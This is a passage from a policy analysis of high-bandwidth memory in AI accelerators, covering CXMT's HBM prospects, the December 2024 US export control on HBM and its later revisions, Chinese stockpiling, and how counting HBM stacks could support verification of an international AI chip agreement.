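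Export controls on equipment may not stop CXMT in the near term. The finest DRAM patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which China cannot buy. But Micron reached the 1b process without EUV by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, and SK hynix's first HBM4 uses 1b dies. Zakaria concludes that CXMT could also reach 1b without EUV. He also finds that Chinese toolmakers can already supply the etching equipment for vias. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (2026) reports that Naura and two other Chinese companies are developing tools to assemble the stacks.

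One reason to expect slower progress is that CXMT makes less profit on a wafer of HBM than on a wafer of ordinary DRAM, which yields more than three times as many bits and earns a higher margin. Its share prospectus describes plans for 29.5 billion yuan of new investment but doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues' forecast of 100,000 wafers assumes that the Chinese government will push the company to make HBM anyway, which seems likely but isn't certain.

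HBM also gets technically harder to make after HBM3E. A competitive HBM4 base die needs an advanced logic process, and China's best chip manufacturer, SMIC, has struggled to get beyond 7 nanometers. CXMT could use a DRAM process for the base die, as Micron did, but Zakaria estimates this would reduce bandwidth by about 10 percent. He expects HBM4E to be much more difficult because CXMT would need both a better base die and DRAM dies made on a process finer than 1b. According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT has enough foreign equipment to expand HBM production only through 2026 or 2027. Samsung and SK hynix have already provided samples of HBM4E.

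Past forecasts were wrong in both directions. In 2024, Ray Wang thought CXMT would need six to eight years to reach HBM3E, then the best HBM, but it was making small quantities within two. Predictions of large volumes, however, have repeatedly been too early. Chinese companies therefore seem likely to announce new generations sooner than outsiders predict and to take longer than planned to make them in bulk.

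SK hynix, Samsung and Micron will probably still make at least 90 percent of the world's HBM in 2028. If CXMT ran 100,000 wafers a month throughout 2028 at its present yield, it would produce about 2.9 billion gigabits, or 5 percent of the 55 billion that market researchers forecast for the world. Doubling the yield would raise its share to about 10 percent. The three companies' lead should last longer in HBM4E and later generations, perhaps into the 2030s, unless China develops its own EUV machines or finds a different way to stack memory.

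Even 5 percent would be 2.9 billion gigabits a year, enough for about 2.5 million accelerators with 144 GB each. An agreement that covered only the three established companies would miss all of these accelerators.

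## The US export control on HBM of December 2024

On December 2, 2024, the United States announced that exporters would need a license to send HBM to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls, added HBM to its control list as a new entry, 3A090.c, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Exporters had until December 31 to comply.

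The control was meant to slow China's production of its own AI accelerators. BIS reasoned that a fast processor is of limited use without fast memory, that almost all advanced chips for AI data centers contain HBM, and that Chinese designers relied on imported stacks. Like the use of HBM as a marker, the control is based on the close link between HBM and AI accelerators, but it applies to the memory before it is attached to a processor.

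### What the entry covers

3A090.c covers memory with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area in square millimeters.

The area is that of the stack, or of the package if the stack is already in one. An HBM3 stack that supplies 819 GB/s and covers about 120 square millimeters has a density of 6.8 GB/s per square millimeter, more than three times the limit.

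The control covers any DRAM above the limit, whether or not it follows JEDEC's HBM standards. Otherwise, a memory maker could have changed a few details of its stacks and sold them as non-HBM memory. The limit also applies to newer products such as SPHBM4, the variant with fewer data lines. At about 2,048 GB/s, an SPHBM4 stack would fall below the limit only if it covered more than 1,000 square millimeters.

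The entry still covers an HBM stack if its maker permanently attaches a logic die that serves as the memory's control interface. This rules out the argument that such a stack is exempt because it is partly a processor. That argument would have become tempting with HBM4, whose base die is usually made with a logic process.

### Why BIS chose density

BIS explains that chip designers could get around a limit on bandwidth alone, at little extra cost, by using more, smaller stacks. If the rule had covered only stacks above 500 GB/s, a memory maker could have split an 819 GB/s HBM3 stack into two half-size stacks of about 410 GB/s each. Both would have been exempt, and the accelerator would have had the same total bandwidth. Splitting a stack halves its area as well as its bandwidth, so the bandwidth density stays at 6.8 GB/s per mm².

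Density also separates HBM from other memory much more clearly than bandwidth does. A first-generation HBM stack supplies 128 GB/s and a GDDR7 chip 112 GB/s, so a bandwidth limit low enough to cover every HBM stack would soon cover graphics memory too. The table uses the bandwidths given earlier and areas rounded from typical package dimensions. The last column shows how large each product could be and still exceed the density limit.

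| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Covered if smaller than (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM1 stack | 128 | 40 | 3.2 | 64 |
| HBM2 stack | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | 128 |
| HBM2E stack | 410–460 | 110 | 3.7–4.2 | 205–230 |
| HBM3 stack | 819 | 120 | 6.8 | 410 |
| HBM3E stack | 1,024–1,229 | 120 | 8.5–10.2 | 512–614 |
| HBM4 stack, standard speed | 2,048 | 120–150 | 14–17 | 1,024 |
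| GDDR7 chip | 112 | 170 | 0.7 | 56 |
| LPDDR5X package, 64 data lines | 68 | 170 | 0.4 | 34 |
| DDR5 chip, 8 data lines | 9 | 90 | 0.1 | 5 |

Even an error of 30 percent in one of these areas would not move any product across the limit. HBM2 has the lowest bandwidth density of any HBM generation, but its density is still about four times that of GDDR7. A GDDR7 chip of the same size would need to run at about 85 Gb/s per data line to reach the limit, three times its present speed, so the limit is unlikely to cover ordinary memory by accident for several years. BIS stated that every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the limit.

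### Stacks and finished chips

Entry 3A090.c does not cover HBM that shares a package with a processor if the package's dominant function is processing, no matter how much HBM the package contains. BIS instead judges the package by its computing speed under the neighboring entries 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which use TPP and performance density (TPP divided by the area of the processor dies).

The US rules treat HBM as a component of AI chips but do not use it to define them. BIS considers the controls on finished products sufficient for HBM already installed in them, and notes that some HBM may end up in consumer electronics that pose no concern.

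This choice spares foreign companies that make the false positives described earlier. Fujitsu's A64FX has four HBM2 stacks but a TPP of only 216, so neither its memory nor its speed brings it under 3A090. But a Chinese company that wanted to build a similar processor with HBM3 would need a license for the stacks. The license requirement affects Chinese designers of supercomputer CPUs and router chips as well as accelerators, because a memory maker can't tell from a stack what the buyer will attach to it.

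The choice also left a gap for accelerators with high memory bandwidth and modest computing speed. In December 2024 Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China, although a memory maker would have needed a license to sell the chip's HBM3 stacks there separately. The entry does not cover accelerators without HBM, so a Chinese designer could use SRAM or GDDR instead.

Near-memory computing products may be hard to classify as either memory or processors. Qualcomm's high-bandwidth compute, for example, puts arithmetic circuits beneath DRAM, and BIS's explanation of the rule gives no numerical test for which function is dominant. A product that counts as a processor would instead face the limits on total processing performance (TPP), which a stack with little computing power could easily stay under.

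### HBM as evidence about a chip

BIS uses HBM as a marker in its rules for chip factories. A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs often can't check what a customer's chip will do, and the customer may lie about its speed. In 2023 BIS therefore issued a red flag, or warning sign, for products that would have more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. The factory should assume a high likelihood that such a product needs a license and investigate before shipping it.

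BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the speed limits. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. When a chip factory or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or finer, BIS presumes that it is a data-center AI chip under 3A090.a. The presumption no longer applies if BIS has approved or authorized the designer, or if a trusted packager attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

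The limit stays at 30 billion transistors for packages with HBM, but for packages without it, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS thus treats the absence of HBM as fairly weak evidence that a chip is not an AI accelerator, since it raises the limit by at most a third. The transistor count matters more in most cases. An H100, with 80 billion transistors, would exceed either limit, while the A64FX, which has HBM but only about 9 billion transistors, would fall below both.

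This is probably the right balance, because some accelerators don't use HBM. A rule that exempted every chip without HBM would have let through Nvidia's GDDR cards. The packager is also the right company to ask, since it knows how many dies are in the package and whether any HBM sits beside them.

### Destinations, foreign-made stacks and licensing

The control requires a license for shipments to Macau or to any country in Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo. Group D:5 includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. A shipment elsewhere also needs a license if the exporter knows that the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

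| Recipient of the HBM | License | Policy on applications |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company in China | Required | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in another region | Required if the exporter knows of the parent | Presumption of denial |
| Plant in China whose parent is in a country outside the group | Required | Presumption of approval |
| Company outside the group with no parent inside it | Not required by this entry | None |

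The HBM control covered many fewer countries than the control on processors. But BIS excluded HBM from two exceptions that let exporters ship some less powerful processors with little or no review, because buyers could divert loose stacks into accelerators for training AI models.

Almost none of this HBM is made in the United States, so BIS controls it through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or equipment. For example, a stack made in Korea is subject to US export law if a major piece of equipment in the plant is a product of American technology.

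In practice the rule covers all three leading suppliers. In explaining a related rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS concluded that American tools are so common that one can presume any chip comes from a plant with at least one of them. This dependence is why the United States can control a product that it barely makes. But the rule would not cover a Chinese memory maker that replaced all its American tools and software, and that company's sales within China would be hard to stop in any case.

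### The exception for older HBM

BIS allows some shipments of older HBM without an individual license. Under *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, the memory's bandwidth density must be below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter, and the exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner country. According to the densities in the table, HBM1 and ordinary HBM2 meet the density limit, but HBM2E and newer generations do not. A faster version of HBM2, at 2.4 Gb/s per pin, has a density of almost exactly 3.3, so whether it qualifies would depend on precise measurements.

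The exporter must sell the stacks to the company that designed the chip and ship them directly to the plant that will package it. Distributors can't take part, and neither can packaging plants in China that also make advanced chips. The finished chip must stay below the limits for AI processors. The remaining requirements depend on who owns the packaging plant.

If the owner is from the United States or a partner country, the plant confirms in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent the chips to the right designer. For any other plant, the exporter has to track the stacks itself:

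1. It records how many stacks it sends to the packaging plant.
2. The plant returns the finished chips to the exporter, not to the customer.
3. The exporter counts the stacks in those chips and compares the total with the number it sent.
4. If the two differ by more than 1 percent, it must resolve the discrepancy before it passes the chips on or ships any more HBM to the same plant or designer.
5. If it can't, it has 60 days from finding the discrepancy to report the quantities, the companies involved and the steps it has taken to BIS.

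The 1 percent tolerance is strict enough that ordinary manufacturing losses would exceed it. Suppose an exporter sends 10,000 stacks for a chip that uses four, and 95 percent of the packages work. The plant returns 2,375 finished chips containing 9,500 stacks, a shortfall of 5 percent. The exporter would therefore have to account for the failed packages too. A wider agreement might use this procedure as a model for tracking stacks.

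Few companies have probably used the exception. BIS expected only ten discrepancy reports a year, although *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024) gave these shipments their own code in US export filings. The exception mainly suits Chinese designers of non-AI chips, such as router chips and FPGAs, for which HBM2 is enough. But memory makers were winding down production of the newer HBM2E in 2025, so little eligible memory may be left.

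### The temporary license and later amendments

Some companies based outside China assemble or test products there for customers elsewhere. To give them time to adjust, BIS expanded an existing temporary license to cover HBM. The license allowed foreign-owned companies in China to continue integrating, assembling, testing and distributing HBM products, as long as the final users of any controlled products were outside the restricted countries. HBM inside a product that didn't itself need a license under these rules could go anywhere.

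BIS set this part of the license to expire on December 31, 2026, but it appears to have lapsed a year early. The paragraph that contained it is empty in a May 2026 copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*. The likely cause is an older rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in which BIS created the advanced-chip license and made that amendment effective only until January 1, 2026. BIS later added the HBM license to the same paragraph. A note above *Supplement No. 2 to Part 736* in the official code gives the same January date.

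BIS does not seem to have restored the paragraph or explained why it disappeared. The affected companies can still apply for individual licenses, with a presumption of approval, so the change mostly adds delay and paperwork.

In November 2026 BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its largest revision of the AI chip rules in almost two years. The rule requires a license for advanced chips going to data centers, in any country, that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other D:5 countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. The new requirement leaves out 3A090.c, which makes sense because HBM on its own can't provide computing to rent.

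The revision also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government had never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, two parts that matter for HBM survived: the worldwide reach over foreign-made products, and an exception for manufacturing advanced chips, which covers HBM. BIS also narrowed the ways factories can overcome the presumption that a chip is an AI chip, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

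### Controls on making HBM

The December 2024 rule also restricts equipment for through-silicon vias, because a ban on imports alone would have left Chinese companies free to buy the tools to make HBM themselves. It covers tools that etch holes for the vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide, if the tools work quickly and evenly enough for mass production. It also covers tools that remove silicon from the back of a wafer to expose the vias.

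BIS changed its definition of advanced DRAM at the same time. American companies and citizens face restrictions on helping Chinese plants that make such DRAM. The old definition depended on how fine the lines in a memory array were, with a limit of 18 nanometers, so a company could stack older dies into HBM without crossing it. The new definition also has a threshold of 0.288 gigabits stored per square millimeter of a stack's footprint.

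Six weeks later, BIS lowered the limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, because its first figure came from a theoretical industry roadmap and missed some real products. It also added any DRAM die with more than 3,000 vias. This second test can catch a plant that makes the dies and leaves the stacking to another company, since a single die can fall below the density limit even when the full stack is far above it. SK hynix's 16 GB HBM3 stack, for example, holds 128 gigabits on about 120 square millimeters, or 1.07 gigabits per square millimeter, but a single die from that stack stores only 0.16.

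### Bandwidth limits on finished chips

The H20, a reduced chip Nvidia made for China, showed the weakness of judging finished chips only by computing speed. Its TPP is 15 percent of the H100's, but its 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth allows it to generate up to 57 tokens a second for a single user in the 70 GB example, compared with 48 for the H100.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The government imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia directly, not by adding a bandwidth limit to the published control list. In July the government said it would grant licenses for the H20.

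A published limit on memory bandwidth followed in January 2026, when the US relaxed its controls on chip exports to China. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, President Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented this. BIS now considers applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Applications for chips at or above either limit still face a presumption of denial.

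| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,820 | 4.8 TB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6.0 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 192 GB | about 36,000 | 8.0 TB/s | No |

BIS evidently set the limits just above the MI325X. Unlike 3A090.c, which divides bandwidth by area, they apply to the chip's total bandwidth. That suits a finished chip, because total bandwidth determines how quickly it can read a model's weights. At 6,500 GB/s, a chip could generate at most 93 tokens a second in the 70 GB example.

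Counting only DRAM bandwidth misses the bandwidth of chips that keep models in SRAM. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU has 150 TB/s of SRAM bandwidth, but it would fall below both limits because its TPP is about 9,840 and it has no DRAM bandwidth that would count. It still doesn't qualify, because the policy applies only to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the policy in January 2026, and the LPU entered full production that August. If BIS updated the date without changing the bandwidth measure, the LPU could qualify.

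An exporter's shipments of a product to China also may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and they may not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment, and the tests must cover memory bandwidth and capacity. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States before they can go on to China.

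The laboratory tests show that officials can verify memory bandwidth on a working chip, at least when the exporter cooperates. The United States now treats HBM installed in a chip very differently from the same memory sold as separate stacks. A million H200s would legally bring 141 million GB of HBM3E into China, while a Chinese company that asked for the stacks alone would almost certainly be refused.

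### Stockpiles and Chinese purchases

AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies bought 7 million HBM chips, worth more than $1 billion, from Samsung in the last month before the control took effect. Huawei and Baidu had already stockpiled 6 million stacks during the nine months when American officials were signaling that a control was coming.

The 7 million are almost certainly whole stacks. At 16 GB per stack and $12 per gigabyte, they would have cost

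7,000,000 × 16 × $12 = $1.34 billion,

which fits Epoch AI's estimate, from trade data, of $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion in Samsung exports to China that December. It would also have been about 7 percent of the world's HBM spending for the whole of 2024, in a single month.

The two purchases total 13 million stacks. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so AI Frontiers calculates that the stockpile is enough for about 1.6 million of these accelerators, assuming no losses in packaging. At the 70 percent yield that the same article applies to Chinese production, it is enough for about 1.1 million. If Chinese companies made 800,000 such accelerators a year, the stockpile would last between one and a half and two years, so most of the control's effect would have been delayed until 2026.

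Chinese purchases of HBM fell once the control applied. Nobody publishes a complete series for China, but Epoch AI's figure for the HBM that the four American designers didn't use gives an upper limit. This remainder averaged about $1.1 billion a quarter in the first three quarters of 2024, jumped to $2.65 billion in the fourth, and averaged less than $0.9 billion a quarter in 2025, although the world market almost doubled. Since the remainder also includes buyers whose purchases were growing, such as Meta, Chinese purchases probably fell by more than the remainder did.

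Reuters found that Chinese chipmakers were paying high prices for foreign HBM, which is further evidence that the control works. The worldwide memory shortage explains part of the high prices, but not why HBM costs so much more in China than elsewhere.

Domestic production has not filled the gap. SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will make 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, less than a sixth of the stockpile. As the stockpile runs down, HBM supply is likely to limit Huawei's accelerator production more than it did in 2025.

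### Criticism and replies

Erich Grunewald and Raghav Akula, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, support controls on HBM but consider this one too weak. Their most convincing complaint is that BIS gave exporters 29 days between the announcement and the deadline. More than half the stockpile arrived in that period. BIS said its staggered dates gave companies time to classify their products and comply. That is reasonable for a complicated rule, but the few companies that sold HBM knew exactly which products it covered. Even without a grace period, the control would not have prevented the earlier purchase of 6 million stacks, so the secrecy of the preparations mattered almost as much as the deadline.

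The equipment controls also have gaps. AI Frontiers notes that companies in Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries with their own export controls are exempt from the rule on foreign-made equipment, and that Dutch and Japanese companies can still sell China older lithography machines. The rule also does not cover tools for hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly without solder bumps and will probably be important for taller stacks. In the same week, the United States added 140 companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, but left off CXMT. Grunewald and Akula attribute this to lobbying from Japan, where the toolmaker Tokyo Electron earned 45 percent of its revenue from China.

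The counterargument is that a looser rule with allied support may achieve more than a stricter one without it. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are home to most of the companies whose cooperation the control requires, and they bear much of its cost, including Samsung's lost sales in China. But this argument explains the exemptions for allied toolmakers better than it explains CXMT's absence from the list, which was a decision for the United States alone.

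AI Frontiers reports that some controlled HBM reached China after the rule took effect, though SemiAnalysis believes this channel has since closed. To strengthen enforcement, Grunewald and Akula want Congress to raise BIS's budget by 60 percent, to $303 million, and to reward people who report violations. The high price of HBM in China makes both proposals more urgent, because the profit from diverting a stack grows as the legal supply shrinks.

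Another objection is that the control helps CXMT by removing its foreign competitors from the Chinese market. Buyers who can't get HBM from SK hynix will accept worse memory from CXMT, and the income and experience help it improve. This drawback is real and will grow if CXMT learns to make HBM in volume. So far, though, CXMT has struggled with yield, not with finding customers. China was also trying to build an independent chip industry before the control, so unrestricted access to foreign HBM would probably have slowed CXMT's progress without stopping it.

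Supporters of the control disagree about the decision to sell H200s to China. The sales weaken the control's effect on China's total computing power, since Chinese AI companies can now import finished accelerators with better memory than Huawei can obtain. But they may strengthen its effect on Huawei, which has to compete with those imports while it is short of HBM. Which effect matters more depends on whether the aim is to limit Chinese AI developers' computing power or to keep China dependent on American chips. The December 2024 control served both aims, and the H200 policy gives up part of the first for the second.

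## Counting AI accelerators from HBM stacks

Memory makers ship HBM stacks as separate parts, so inspectors could work out how many AI accelerators the world makes by counting stacks at the memory makers' plants and again at the packaging plants. With full access to the packaging plants, the count could be almost exact. It would be a poor guide to the chips' computing power, though, because one accelerator can be several times faster than another with similar memory.

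### How a count would work

1. Each memory maker declares the stacks it ships, with their type, serial numbers and destination.
2. Each packaging plant declares how many stacks it received, mounted and scrapped, and how many it still has in store.
3. Inspectors compare the shipments with the receipts. Any difference should consist of stacks in transit.
4. Inspectors count the finished packages and examine a sample, by X-ray or by opening them, to see how many stacks each type has and what kind of processor sits beside them.
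5. They check the store and the scrap against the plant's figures.

The balance for one plant is:

unaccounted stacks = opening inventory + stacks received − stacks in finished packages − stacks scrapped − closing inventory.

Nuclear inspectors use the same sum for uranium and plutonium and call the result "material unaccounted for". According to a US Department of Energy glossary, it should be zero for material in separate items, and any other result needs investigation. For bulk material, inspectors expect some discrepancy because no measurement is perfect. HBM stacks are separate items, so inspectors can hold a packaging plant to the stricter standard.

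Suppose a plant starts the month with 40,000 HBM stacks in storage and receives 500,000 more. It builds 60,000 packages with eight stacks each, and 3,000 of the packages fail. The finished packages contain 456,000 stacks and the failed ones 24,000, so 60,000 should remain in storage. If inspectors find only 58,400, the missing 1,600 could equip 200 accelerators.

A plant diverting stacks would probably report them as scrap. Epoch AI puts the yield of the most mature version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging at 95 to 99 percent, so a plant that lost 1 percent of its packages could claim to lose 5 percent without arousing suspicion. In the example, that would free 19,200 stacks a month, enough for 2,400 accelerators. Inspectors would therefore have to see the failed packages and watch the plant destroy them. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial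 Superintelligence* has such a rule for finished AI chips, which count as working until officials certify their destruction.

HBM stacks in a finished package may still be removed and used elsewhere. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that distributors supplied China with HBM attached to non-functional chips, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory. An inspector who only counted packages would have recorded these stacks as used. Testing a sample of the processors would reveal that they don't work.

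For the whole world, the calculation needs a few more terms:

accelerators = (stacks shipped − growth in inventories − packaging losses − stacks in non-AI chips) ÷ average stacks per accelerator.

### Stacks per accelerator

Epoch AI gives the memory of the Huawei chips in the table. The other figures follow from the designers' published specifications.

| Accelerator | HBM stacks | HBM capacity |
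|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5 | 80 GB |
| Nvidia H20 | 6 | 96 GB |
| Nvidia H200 | 6 | 141 GB |
| Nvidia B200 | 8 | 192 GB |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 288 GB |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 288 GB |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 288 GB |
| AMD MI455X | 12 | 432 GB |
| Google TPU v6e | 2 | 32 GB |
| Google TPU v7 | 8 | 192 GB |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4 | 96 GB |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 4 | 144 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 4 | 64 GB |
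| Huawei Ascend 910C | 8 | 128 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 4 | 96 GB |

Stacks are a better unit than capacity for counting chips, because the number of stacks per chip varies by a factor of six and the capacity per chip by more than thirteen. The table omits Huawei's Ascend 950PR because the chip probably uses a slower type of memory. Epoch AI expects the 950PR to make up half of the 1.5 million accelerators Huawei produces in 2026, and a count of HBM stacks would miss that half.

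The average number of HBM stacks per chip depends on how many of each type the designers make. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI estimates 310,000 TPU v7s, 131,000 TPU v6es and 390,000 Amazon chips, which it treats as Trainium2s. It also expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips over the year, mostly B300s and Rubins. Adding a quarter of those to the TPUs and Amazon chips gives 2.3 million chips with 16.1 million stacks, an average of 7.0 per chip.

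### From a year's stacks to a number of chips

Suppose memory makers declare that they shipped 100 million stacks in a year. This is roughly what the world's $35 billion of HBM spending in 2025 would have bought at $12 per gigabyte, if the average stack held 29 GB. Suppose also that inventories grew by 5 million stacks, that 3 percent of the rest were lost in packaging, and that 5 percent of the stacks in finished packages went into non-AI chips. In millions, the count is then

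(100 − 5 − 2.9 − 4.6) ÷ 7 = 12.5 million accelerators.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges for inventories and stacks per accelerator are guesses at what an observer without access to the packaging plants might have to allow for.

| Unknown | Range | Accelerators (millions) | Spread (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging losses | 1% to 5% | 12.8 to 12.2 | 0.5 |
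| Non-AI share of finished stacks | 3% to 10% | 12.8 to 11.8 | 0.9 |
| Growth in inventories | 0 to 10 million stacks | 13.2 to 11.8 | 1.3 |
| Average stacks per accelerator | 6 to 8 | 14.6 to 10.9 | 3.6 |

Uncertainty about the average number of stacks per accelerator widens the range more than the other three unknowns combined. If every assumption is wrong in the same direction, the number of accelerators could be anywhere from 9.6 to 16.0 million. An inspector in the packaging plants would see how many stacks each type of package has. Knowing that the average was 7 would narrow the range to between 11.0 and 13.7 million, and the plants' declarations would narrow it further.

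This is a count of chips made, which can differ from the number in use. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025.

### Why the count says little about computing power

Counting stacks would make a shipment of Nvidia's H20s, which have six stacks each, look slightly larger than the same number of H100s, which have five. But the H100's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, or eight times as much per stack.

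Newer chips widen the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 5.9 million chips of 2026 will have the computing speed of 23 million H100s, an average of 3.9 H100s per chip.

| Chip | Stacks | Speed in H100s | Speed per stack in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 4 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Nvidia H100 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 192 GB | 8 | 2.3 | 0.28 |
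| Nvidia's average for 2026 | 8 | 3.9 | 0.49 |

The same 100 million stacks could thus go into chips with the combined computing speed of 2.5 million H100s or 49 million, depending on which of these chips used them. To estimate computing speed, inspectors would need to know the type of processor as well as the number of stacks.

HBM is a better guide to how fast a country's chips can generate text than to their computing speed, because generating text depends on memory bandwidth. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with the accelerators Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone. In 2026, Nvidia's chips have 2.7 times as much computing speed per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, but about the same bandwidth per gigabyte. The similarity in bandwidth may not last, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to have 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte by 2028, and nine times as much computing speed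 per gigabyte.

A fixed cap on stacks would become looser as chips improved. Ten million stacks a year would allow two million H100s. The same cap would allow only 1.25 million of Nvidia's 2026 chips, but they would have the computing speed of 4.9 million H100s.

A cap in gigabytes would work better at first, because memory per chip has also grown. Ten million 16 GB stacks hold 160 million GB, enough for 556,000 chips with 288 GB each, or the computing power of 2.2 million H100s at Nvidia's 2026 average. But designers can change the amount of memory per chip. Epoch AI's central estimate for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra is 38,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which makes it as fast as 9.6 H100s. If each Rubin Ultra has a terabyte of memory, as Nvidia first planned, 160 million GB would allow the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. If each has 192 GB, the smallest amount reported, the same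 cap would allow the computing power of 8 million.

A cap would push designers toward such chips. They would pair more computing power with less memory if the cap were on gigabytes, or use fewer, taller stacks if it were on the number of stacks. Regulators would have to revise either cap with each generation, or use the stack count only to find the chips and limit their total processing performance (TPP) directly.

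### What outsiders can already infer

No memory maker publishes the number of stacks it ships, but trade statistics give some idea of their value. According to Kwon Seo-ah, Bernstein based its third-quarter estimates for Samsung and SK hynix on South Korea's exports by province. It attributed HBM exports from South Chungcheong to Samsung, which packages its HBM there, and those from North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi to SK hynix. *Samsung chairman reviews HBM4 supply as revenue tops US$1 billion* (Wang, 2026) supports the match for Samsung, reporting that the company's chairman went to Cheonan, in South Chungcheong, to review HBM production.

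The match for SK hynix is less certain. Gyeonggi also contains Samsung's DRAM plants in Pyeongtaek and Hwaseong, so the method would credit SK hynix with any HBM that Samsung exported from there. Timing is another source of error, because a company may record a sale in a different quarter from the export, and exports from SK hynix's two provinces almost doubled from August to September.

Bernstein also divided the value of exports by their weight as a rough guide to price. Samsung's figure for September was about four times SK hynix's, which Bernstein took as a sign that Samsung had become more competitive in HBM4. Kwon Seo-ah notes that this doesn't mean Samsung's HBM sold for four times as much. A gap that large suggests that the exports differ in more than price. SK hynix's figures could include heavier packing material or some cheaper products.

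Export destinations are even harder to interpret. Malaysia received 22 percent of South Korea's HBM exports in September, and Bernstein believes SK hynix accounted for much of this, but the final buyers may not be Malaysian companies. *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026) reports a similar Bank of Korea finding for all chip exports, which seem to be spreading to more countries while the industry relies increasingly on American technology companies.

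Converting revenue to stacks also requires assuming a price. At $12 per gigabyte, the $16.3 billion that Bernstein estimated for the two companies together would equal 38 million stacks of 36 GB. If the newer memory had raised the average price to $20, the same revenue would equal only 23 million. Customs data are therefore more useful for tracking changes in a company's HBM business than for counting chips. South Korea's figures also leave out Micron, which makes its HBM elsewhere.

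Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's remaining stockpile starts from stacks instead of money. It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million foreign stacks that reached China before the US control, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, these used

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks.

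The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield. But this estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors change it a lot. It falls to 150,000 if Huawei received 70 percent of the stacks instead of 80, and rises to 410,000 if it received 90 percent. A ten-point error in the packaging yield has the same effect.

Smuggled stacks add to this uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates their number from the monthly revenue of two distributors allegedly involved in the smuggling. It assumes revenue above the usual level came from HBM sales at $15 per gigabyte, and it calls the result highly speculative.

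### What treaty proposals ask of HBM makers

The draft superintelligence agreement from November 2025 uses accelerator memory in its definition of a large cluster. It would monitor any group of connected AI chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either combined computing speed (a TPP of 253,184) or combined memory (1,280 GB). The table shows how many chips of each kind it would take to exceed these limits.

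| Chip | Chips to exceed the memory limit | Chips to exceed the computing limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 17 | 17 |
| Nvidia H20 | 14 | 107 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 192 GB | 7 | 8 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 14 | 32 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | 2,561, if SRAM counts | 26 |

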